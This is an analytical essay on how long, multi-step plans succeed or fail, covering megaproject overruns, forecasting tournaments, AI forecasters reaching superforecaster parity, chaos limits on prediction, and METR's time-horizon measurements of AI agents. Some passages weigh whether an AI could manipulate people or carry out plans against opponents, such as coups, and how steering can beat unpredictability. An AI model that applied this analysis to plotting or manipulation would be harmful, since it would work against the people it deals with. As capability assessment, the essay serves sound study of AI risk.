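No agency publishes this information, so researchers have to collect it one project at a time. For *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Flyvbjerg and Bester collected it for 2,062 public projects from accounts, auditors' records, questionnaires, interviews and other studies, keeping only figures that documents could support. They compare each project's costs and benefits with the estimates that existed when the responsible body formally decided to build. Costs are construction costs, adjusted for inflation. Benefits are usually those of the first year, such as the number of passengers on a new railway, so a line that fills up slowly may count as a disappointment.

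The researchers had both cost and benefit figures for only 327 of the 2,062 projects. They had to use whatever projects they could get data on, not a random sample. They think this makes the record look better than it is, because managers of bad projects have more reason to keep their figures private.

### One in a thousand or one in two hundred

Flyvbjerg (2014) reports in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* that about one megaproject in ten kept to its budget, one in ten kept to its schedule, and one in ten delivered its benefits. He multiplied these rates to estimate that about one in a thousand did all three. This assumes that the three outcomes are independent, which is unlikely because a delay also raises costs by keeping workers on site for longer. Flyvbjerg reports that each extra year of construction went with a cost overrun about 4.6 percentage points higher.

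Suppose instead that three in ten of the projects on budget are also on time, and that one in six of those also delivers its benefits. The share that does all three is then 0.1 × 0.3 × 1/6, or 0.5%, even if projects still meet each target only one time in ten. Correlation can therefore raise the estimate fivefold, which is the gap between the 2014 estimate and the later count of 0.5%.

But correlation may not have produced that gap. In the later data, about half of the projects kept to their budgets, rather than one in ten. That difference alone is enough to produce the gap, since 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 is also 0.5%. The later data include the rates for schedule and benefits only among projects that had already met the earlier targets, so we can't tell from them how strong the correlation is.

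The figure for benefits is also puzzling. The percentages imply that only about one in seventeen of the projects that finished on budget and on time also delivered their promised benefits (0.5% out of 8.5%). Yet Flyvbjerg and Bester found that projects delivered 94% of their forecast benefits on average, which would normally mean that a fair number beat the forecast. They warn that their samples of benefits are small. The famous 0.5% is probably the least reliable of the three figures.

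### Is there an iron law?

Flyvbjerg's "iron law of megaprojects" is that they run "over budget, over time, over and over again". Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the study of 258 transport projects that began this work. They objected that its sample did not represent transport projects in general, and that it exaggerated overruns by measuring them from the decision to build instead of from the signing of contracts, by which time estimates are usually better.

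Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that they wanted to know whether the people who approved a project were well informed, so the right baseline was the estimate those people saw, while the contract price was the right baseline for judging contractors. They had said from the start that their sample was probably unrepresentative and that they expected the true overruns to be larger. They also noted that 55 of the 58 Australian projects in Love's own earlier sample had gone over budget, even measured from the contract price.

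Their reply is convincing on the baseline but weaker on the data, which outsiders cannot check because, Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain, many of their sources insist on confidentiality. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, instead used public records on all 138 major road schemes that England's highways agency completed between 2001 and 2016. Measured from the final decision to invest, the median overrun was 2.4%, and 42% of the schemes cost no more than planned. Of the 131 schemes with data on benefits, 93% had benefits worth at least as much as they cost.

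In Sweden, the size of the measured cost overrun depends heavily on which estimate is used as the baseline. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) followed Swedish road and rail projects from their first appearance in the national plan. Their estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average before the government gave the final go-ahead, and by only 7% afterwards. Flyvbjerg and Bester's averages, also measured from the decision to build, are 24% for roads and 40% for rail. Eliasson adjusts for construction prices, which rose faster than general inflation, but this adjustment is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

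The Swedish figures support both sides. Measured from the formal decision, costs in Sweden stay close to budget. But the government hardly ever drops a project once it is in the plan, so the real decision arguably comes years earlier, when estimates are on average still far too low. Even measured from that earlier point, most projects did not have large increases. Half rose by 20% or less, and a minority with enormous increases pulled up the average.

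The critics are right that this is not a law. Experienced agencies building ordinary roads can keep close to their budgets, and English performance improved over the period. Half of the projects in the database were on budget, which fits the slogan poorly. But most of the English schemes cost tens of millions of pounds, so they are weak evidence about projects a hundred times larger, and nobody has produced a comparable record of nuclear plants finishing on budget.

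### Late, expensive and working

Even if the 0.5% is right, it measures how often projects go to plan, and a project can miss its plan and still achieve its goal. The James Webb Space Telescope went 450% over budget, and it works. The Sydney Opera House went 1,400% over budget, but *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* points out that its promoters wanted a building that would make Sydney famous, and they got one.

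The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France is harder to classify, because whether it succeeded depends on the goal. It works as a rail link, and the service is fast and convenient, but it was a poor investment. According to Flyvbjerg, construction cost 80% more than planned and revenue was half the forecast. He cites a later evaluation which concluded that the British economy would have been better off without the tunnel.

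A plan can also be carried out successfully without achieving its goal. The Project Management Institute gives the example of a German supermarket company that paid half a billion euros for new accounting software. The software was ready on schedule and won awards, but a new chief executive scrapped it fifteen months later because it did not suit the business.

Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* reports that Flyvbjerg's database includes only completed projects, so it cannot show how many never get finished. Leaving those out hardly changes the rate of plan success but could greatly inflate the rate of goal success. If builders abandoned one project in five, the share meeting all three promises would fall only from 0.5% to 0.4%, while the share producing anything at all would fall from 100% to 80%.

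There seems to be no good worldwide figure for how often megaprojects are abandoned. In Sweden it is rare. The government revises its plan every four years and usually drops only a few projects, often none. Britain abandoned part of High Speed 2, a railway from London to the north of England. Landman, in *The statistical blind spot in infrastructure risk analysis*, notes that the railway was priced at about £33 billion in 2012. By the time the government cancelled the northern section in 2023, some estimates for the much smaller railway that remained were close to £100 billion.

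### What slack buys

Builders can finish so many projects that go badly wrong because they can usually spend more time and money fixing what failed. Suppose a project has twenty stages, each with a 90% chance of working at the first attempt, and the builders can repeat a failed stage as often as they need to. Every stage works first time in only 12% of such projects. But the builders always finish eventually, and since each stage takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, the whole project needs only about 11% more work than planned. If each stage had a 50% chance, the odds of every stage working first time would be about one in a million, but the project would take only twice the planned work on average.

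This depends on failures leaving the earlier work intact and on someone continuing to pay. Sponsors often keep paying because they have already spent so much and because cancelling a promised railway angers voters. The private company that owned the Channel Tunnel became insolvent and its investors lost money, but the restructured company kept the tunnel open. The exiles at the Bay of Pigs had neither time nor a sponsor willing to commit more.

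The parties whose help a project needs can take advantage of this commitment. Eliasson describes landowners and local councils demanding expensive additions in return for their cooperation, because they know that the government will not cancel the project. Their demands raise the cost, but unlike an enemy, they have no reason to raise it so high that the project collapses.

### Why estimates fall short

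Flyvbjerg gives two main explanations for bad estimates. One is the optimism that Tversky and Kahneman described in people who imagine a plan as a scenario. The other is deliberate understatement by people who want their project approved. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote that the first budget of a civic project is "really just a down payment". When promoters do this, their own plan to get the project built may succeed even though the official plan fails.

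A third cause is exposure to rare shocks. Flyvbjerg calls the construction period a "window of doom" because a recession, an election or a flood can disrupt the project during that time. If a serious shock has a 5% chance of happening each year, a three-year project has a 14% chance of meeting at least one, and a twelve-year project has a 46% chance. The worst overruns are very large. Among information technology projects, 18% ran more than 50% over budget, and those projects had an average overrun of 447%.

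Eliasson shows that overruns would appear even if every estimate were honest and unbiased. Suppose ten possible roads would each cost 100, and engineers estimate five of them at 80 and five at 120. The estimates are right on average, but a government that builds the five roads with the lowest estimates will overspend by 25%. Coup plotters who act only when their chances look good can be disappointed on average for the same reason, even if they are not optimistic by nature.

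The critics have other explanations. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, argue that the evidence for optimism as the main cause comes from flawed methods. Ika, Pinto and Love (2022), in *Moving Beyond the Planning Fallacy*, compare the optimism explanation with the economist Albert Hirschman's "Hiding Hand". Hirschman thought that planners underestimate both the difficulties and their ability to solve them, so their ignorance gets useful projects started. Flyvbjerg and Bester tested this and found that in 80% of projects, higher benefits did not make up for higher costs. That counts against Hirschman's idea as a general rule, though a sizeable minority of projects fit it.

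Overruns alone don't show which of these causes is responsible. A more capable planner could correct for optimism and foresee some of the shocks, but would not remove every cause. Promoters who understate costs on purpose already know their estimates are too low, and more capable promoters might only understate costs more convincingly.

### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg's remedy for bad estimates is *reference class forecasting*, which applies base rates to budgets and schedules. The planner collects similar past projects, works out how far each one missed its estimate, and uses that distribution to adjust the new project's estimate. For example, the National Infrastructure Commission's *Nuclear power reference classes* has data on 128 pressurised water reactors, the most common kind of nuclear reactor. Their median cost overrun was 47%, so a planner who wants an even chance of staying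 within budget would add 47% to an ordinary estimate. Being right on average over many reactors would mean adding the mean overrun, which was 95%.

Like any base rate, the resulting forecast allows for surprises that nobody could have listed. The method also seems to help. Eliasson cites a study finding that British overruns fell after the government adopted it. But a larger budget turns some plan failures into plan successes without making the projects easier to build, so it may leave goal success unchanged.

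It also has little effect on which projects get chosen. If a government adds 47% to the estimate for every reactor, their ranking by cost stays the same, so the government may still pick the wrong one. Love, Ika and Pinto add in *Homo Heuristicus* that statistical methods like this handle known kinds of risk but often miss the uncertainty in a particular project. The problem is worst for a project with few real precedents, though people are too quick to claim that theirs has few. Alexander Budzier, who works with Flyvbjerg, told the Project Management Institute that the strongest warning sign of a cost blowout is a team that calls its project unique.

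### Solar farms and nuclear plants

Average overruns in Flyvbjerg's database differ greatly by project type. The energy figures come from Inside Climate News, and those for the Olympic Games and nuclear waste storage come from *The sobering reality of project cost overruns*.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |
| Nuclear power plants | 120% |
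| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Fossil fuel power plants | 16% |
| Wind farms | 13% |
| Electricity transmission lines | 8% |
| Solar farms | 1% |

Flyvbjerg attributes much of this to *modularity*, building something large out of many small, repeated parts. A solar farm has thousands of almost identical panels. Workers make fewer mistakes on the second hundred than on the first, which raises per-step reliability. A faulty panel does not stop the others from working and is cheap to replace, so nearly every failure is recoverable. A nuclear plant is closer to a single large object that has to be almost perfect before it can run. The Olympic Games lose most of what the last hosts learned because they move to a new city each time. Their opening date is also almost impossible to postpone, so the organisers have to solve problems by spending more.

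Researchers at Boston University also found that energy projects ran over budget by an average of 40%, and nuclear plants by 102.5%. Air Quality News reports that solar projects in the same study kept closer to their budgets as the technology matured, while overruns on nuclear and fossil fuel plants grew. So experience alone does not improve reliability, and it seems to help most when the next job closely resembles the last one.

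Solar farms are also quicker to build, simpler and much less dangerous than reactors, and these differences probably explain part of the gap. Makers of small modular reactors hope to test the idea by producing nuclear plants in factories. Flyvbjerg told Inside Climate News that the first of these plants can be expected to run late and over budget, given the record of earlier nuclear projects.

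## Forecasting tournaments: how far ahead skill can see

A builder who misjudges the future usually loses money and time, but a planner with opponents may lose more, as Russia did when Ukrainians did not react to the invasion as its planners had predicted. Since the 1980s researchers have measured how well people can predict political events, and how far ahead, by asking them for probabilities and comparing these with what happens.

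### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large study of this kind and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions. Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, explains that the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Most predictions were for one, three or five years ahead.

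*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects the common belief that the study showed experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. The study did find that experts struggled to outperform people from other fields. They also had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates when they predicted changes of leader, policy or economic conditions. Accuracy fell as the events became more distant, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject. Experts who disliked ambiguity were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts within their own field.

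The experts took part anonymously and had nothing to win, so the study measured typical performance and not the best that people could do.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a tournament among five teams to find out how accurate forecasts could become. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes hundreds of questions over four years, generally about events more than a month but less than a year away. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013.

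IARPA compared the teams by their *Brier scores*. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters can expect a worse score if they exaggerate their confidence. For example, a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, and 0.25 by reporting 90%.

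The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its best methods did 40% better than the other teams and 60% better than the average forecast of a control group whose members worked alone and without training. Recruiting better forecasters, training them and having them work together each improved results by roughly 10%, and better ways of combining their forecasts improved them by about 35%. Each year the project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", into elite teams. Their scores did not slip back towards the average the next year, as they should have if luck had put them at the top.

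A gain of that size would matter a great deal to a planner. Suppose a forecaster gives every event either an 80% or a 20% chance, and those probabilities are accurate. The forecaster's average Brier score is then 0.16. Cutting it by 60% is equivalent to giving accurate forecasts of about 93% or 7% instead. If a plan needs ten independent events to each turn out the likelier way, its chance of success rises from 11% to about 48%. The 80% starting figure is invented, but skill at prediction clearly can make a large difference over horizons of less than a year.

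### Twenty-five years ahead

Tetlock had also put much longer-range questions to small groups of forecasters in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 the 25-year answers could be scored. The questions were about slow changes: whether particular countries would test and declare nuclear weapons, and whether particular borders would move. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) measures accuracy by how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1.

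| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The nuclear specialists were almost as accurate when they forecast twenty years further ahead. This is surprising, but it rests on 15 specialists and three countries that went nuclear: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The specialists had also given Iran, on average, a 52% chance of building a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues concede that if Iran had built one and its neighbours had followed, the specialists' advantage would have vanished quickly.

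The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that are not obvious to everyone. A country needs certain technology and incentives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for them. Border changes have too many local causes for a specialist to do the same. If this is right, how far ahead a forecast looks matters less than the kind of event. Whether a particular minister will back down next spring seems more like a border change than a nuclear programme, so expertise would probably help a planner less in predicting it.

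Better evidence on long-range forecasting is scarce. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that past long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score.

### AI forecasters draw level

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) regularly compares AI systems' forecasts with people's. It releases 1,000 questions every two weeks, some built from data series such as share prices and others taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In the first round, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best model. A later update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

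AI caught up with superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on the market questions, which depend more on judgement about one-off events.

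Results from the forecasting platform Metaculus are similar. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in the spring 2026 tournament. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete together, and that AI held five of the top ten places. A year earlier de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, had written that language models could not compete with the best people.

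Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters on ForecastBench last answered questions in 2024, under time pressure and without working in teams, so the comparison with newer systems relies on a statistical adjustment. The criticism is fair, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts. It adds that some models copy market prices when they can see them. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that by August no entrant on ForecastBench, human or AI, had clearly beaten the market prices it was given. These problems weaken the ForecastBench result, but the Metaculus teams answered identical questions and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, so AI still seems to have matched professional forecasters on questions of this kind.

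However, most of the questions were short-range. Those in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved within about five months. ForecastBench has questions about events up to ten years ahead, but no one can yet score a 2026 system on them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that success on short-range questions may not carry over to longer-range ones.

### When better models forecast worse

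Some evidence suggests that more capable models' advantage in short-range forecasting does not always carry over to longer horizons. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had 28 models predict quantities such as population and treasury in simulated games of Freeciv, a strategy game about building empires. At the shortest horizon, more capable models made better forecasts, with a rank correlation of +0.67 between capability and accuracy. At the longest, the correlation was −0.42, so more capable models tended to do worse.

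The trouble came from growth that speeds up and then stops. The better models spotted the acceleration and projected it further, so their high-end estimates were much too high when a war or some other shock ended it. Merrill and colleagues checked this with simulated epidemics where cases rose exponentially until a public health intervention, and more capable models again did worse. With steady growth instead of exponential growth, and the same sudden drops, more capable models did better. On records of American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962, the models showed the same reversal as in the game, from +0.64 two weeks ahead to −0.41 at twenty weeks.

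The usual tests would not detect this, because they score forecasts of whether a quantity will pass some threshold. A forecaster who wrongly predicts that it will gets the same Brier score whether the quantity falls short slightly or by a factor of a million. On yes-or-no questions about the same game, the more capable models did better.

This looks more like a flaw in how the models forecast than a limit on what anyone could predict. Given a series from Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but extrapolated the trend anyway and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high. Telling models what they were forecasting reversed the effect for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. Newer models may do better, though Merrill and colleagues doubt that scale alone will fix the problem.

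Forecasters can also expect too little change. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year, and AI did solve one.

### What a planner needs to predict

A planner also needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen *if* someone takes a certain step. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions in November 2026, though they expected it to improve gradually.

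Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Precautions against coups, for example, may look harmful only because governments already in trouble are the ones that take them. The planner needs to know what a step itself would cause, but past cases rarely differ in that step alone. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with Freeciv because they can replay a game with a single change.

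Forecasting tournaments also don't test how well people can predict opponents who have reason to make the predictions wrong, as a government does when someone plots against it. Zimbabwe's leaders, for example, had no such reason when the Good Judgment Project made forecasts about them.

### Pinball and the limits of prediction

All these results show how well people and AI systems predict today. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that some predictions will remain impossible for any intelligence because of *chaos*, the tendency of some systems to magnify small uncertainties exponentially. After about ten days, for example, a weather forecast is a worse guide than the average weather for that place and season.

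A simplified game of pinball shows how quickly this can happen. A ball bounces without friction among three round bumpers, each with a radius R of 2 cm, separated by gaps L of 5 cm. If we know the ball's path only to within a small distance d, the angle of the curved surface where it hits a bumper is uncertain by at least d/R. The bounce doubles this, so the ball's new direction is uncertain by at least 2d/R. After the ball crosses the gap, its position is uncertain by at least 2dL/R, which is 5d.

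Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. An uncertainty the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a bumper, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one.

Better measurement helps very little in this game, because predicting each extra bounce takes a measurement five times as precise. Improving precision from a thousandth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, a ten-thousandfold gain, adds fewer than six bounces. Cutting the measurement error tenfold adds about 1.4 bounces, whereas cutting the error rate tenfold in a plan whose steps fail independently makes the feasible plan ten times as long. The game is an extreme case of the diminishing returns to intelligence that the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect over long horizons.

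Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to manipulate people precisely over long periods. They admit that although single neurons can behave chaotically, nobody knows how much this affects what a person does. They also accept that overall patterns can be predictable even when the details are not, as with climate and weather.

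### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger and Johnson claim only that chaos puts ceilings on some abilities. One objection is that people manage to plan in the same chaotic world, so chaos can't make planning impossible for an AI. That is true, but it is mostly compatible with their claim.

A better objection is that the pinball calculation does not show how much predictable structure people have yet to find. The ceiling on political forecasting could be just above the best human forecasters or far above them. The Good Judgment Project showed that forecasts could be much more accurate than those of ordinary forecasters, even on questions that many people had thought impossible to predict. AI has since come to match the best human forecasters in about two years, and there is no particular reason to think that progress will stop exactly there. But these gains were all on fairly short-range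 questions, and nobody has shown similar gains on questions about events many years away.

The most important reply is that an agent can often control what it can't predict. Good pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps where its path is predictable, so the ball spends little time among the bumpers. Or suppose a player could nudge the ball to within a millimetre of the path they wanted after every bounce. The error would grow to about five millimetres by the next bumper, and the player could then correct it again. They could keep the ball close to that path indefinitely, even though they could never predict its path from the start with measurements that crude.

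The chaos argument is therefore strong against plans that fix every step in advance, but weak against a planner who can watch what happens and adjust. To adjust, the planner has to notice a problem in time and be able to correct it. This is harder in a social setting with opponents, where the planner may learn too late that someone has changed sides, each correction might reveal the plan, and the opponents are adjusting too. Kermit Roosevelt still had the means to improvise in Tehran when the first plan failed, but Russia's forces around Kyiv had no fallback.

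## AI agents on long technical tasks

An agent pursuing a goal has to notice and correct its errors, which is easier in software than in politics. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and an agent can usually change it and run it again within minutes. So if AI agents can carry out long sequences of steps in any field, they should be able to do so in technical work.

### How METR measures time horizons

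The best-known measurements come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of each task is the geometric mean of how long their successful attempts took. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

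METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. If h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls, the predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, this is one half. Setting it to 80% gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes human professionals, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The professionals start with no knowledge of the project, so an experienced employee would often finish sooner than they do. For longer tasks, METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand separate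 one-hour maths problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out.

### From four minutes to a working week

METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about four minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR found that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

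That is at the high end of what one well-informed forecaster expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours.

The doubling time depends on the period measured. METR earlier estimated it at 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would increase tenfold each year, and the 50% horizon would grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months.

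Estimates of the longest horizons are the least certain. Before the November update, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take more than 30. METR had timed people on just five of those 31. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the estimate fell to about seven hours when METR left out the publicly available tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but its full title still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

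We can be more confident in the growth rate of time horizons than in any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

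### Tidy tasks and messy work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

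Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. Naam extrapolates from benchmarks to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9, so the benchmark horizon is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's. Comparing the same models on both measures reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

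Part of this gap may come from the method. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from a different index of AI capability, not measured by METR. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do as asked. If a fifth of the requests inside a company were impossible, no model could exceed 80% success at any task length. But even a gap several times smaller would matter for long plans that involve other people, which resemble messy office work more than self-contained programming tasks.

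### A constant risk of failure

A plan with many necessary steps needs far better than even odds on each one, so horizons at high reliability matter more here than the 50% horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate them in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with length measured in human working time. Statisticians call this a *constant hazard*. Success then decays as a radioactive substance does, and if T50 is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

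2^(−t/T50).

If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its chance of success compounds over minutes as it would over steps. Such an agent succeeds half the time on a task of length T50, a quarter of the time on one twice as long, and an eighth of the time on one three times as long.

Setting 2^(−t/T50) equal to a success rate s and solving for t gives the horizon for that rate, t = T50 × log₂(1/s). The multiplier log₂(1/s) is about 0.32 for 80% and 0.0145 for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours, a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of under a minute and a half.

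On this model, an agent that can do two days' work half the time can do only a quarter of an hour's work 99% of the time. But although the 99% horizon is about 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, six doublings would bring it to the current 50% horizon. If horizons at every level of reliability keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon does. METR expects the trend at high reliability to be similar. It does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

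### Which curve fits better

METR's logistic curve and Ord's formula give very different results for both short and long tasks. The table shows roughly what each implies for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column uses a version of METR's curve with the same steepness for every model.

| | Constant hazard | METR's standard curve | Same steepness for every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 12 hours | 8.4 hours |
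| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 20 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Success on a task ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 20% | 13% |

The two logistic curves make the agent look less successful on short tasks and far more successful on very long ones. The figures for 99% and for the longest tasks are extrapolations, since METR had no tasks long enough to check the last row.

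In a research note, METR compared its standard curve with eleven alternatives by testing how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The curve with the same steepness for every model did best. METR tested the Weibull curve, in which the chance of success is 2^(−(t/T50)^k), but did not separately test the special case k = 1, which is Ord's constant-hazard formula. METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a k of about 0.5. The chance of success on a task four times as long as T50 would then be 25%, compared with 6% under a constant hazard.

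Flaws in the data make METR's standard curve exaggerate how far recent models depart from a constant hazard. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, which makes the fitted curve too flat. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Errors in the human completion times also flatten the curve. Correcting for those errors raises k to about 0.66 and puts the 80% horizon at about 18% of the 50% horizon, well below the 32% that Ord's constant hazard predicts. A risk that grows more slowly than task length therefore still fits recent models better than a constant hazard does.

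Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reached a compatible result by estimating from METR's data how difficulty rises with task length. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Under a constant hazard, the half-hour tasks would carry fifteen times the risk. Beyond half an hour, each doubling of length added about the same amount of difficulty. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

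The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how well they suit a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came from random mistakes made at a steady rate, most tasks would have shown mixed results.

A hypothetical example shows how this changes the curve. Suppose an agent faces a constant hazard within each task, but its 50% horizon is 2 hours on half the tasks and 50 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 6.9 hours and its 80% horizon is about 1.4 hours, or a fifth as long. If the hazard were the same on every task, the 80% horizon would be a third as long. On tasks of 69 hours, ten times the overall 50% horizon, the agent succeeds 19% of the time, compared with 0.1% if the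 hazard were the same on every task. Nearly all of its successes at that length are on tasks with the 50-hour horizon.

An agent's average horizon is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a particular long plan. It could work far longer than that horizon if the plan suits its skills, or fail immediately on every attempt if it lacks one skill the plan requires.

### Small gains and repeated errors

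An agent can fail a long task because it can't work out what to do, or because it makes a mistake in one of the many steps. Sinha and colleagues isolated the second problem in their running-sum experiment by giving models the plan and all the facts they needed. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn, as the compounding formula predicts.

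Larger models were also more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. If each failure raises the risk of the next, assuming a constant hazard rate would be too optimistic.

Models that reason at length before answering avoided this problem, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 could carry out more than a thousand steps in a single turn. Within about a year of the first reasoning models, this different way of using language models had removed what had looked like a general weakness.

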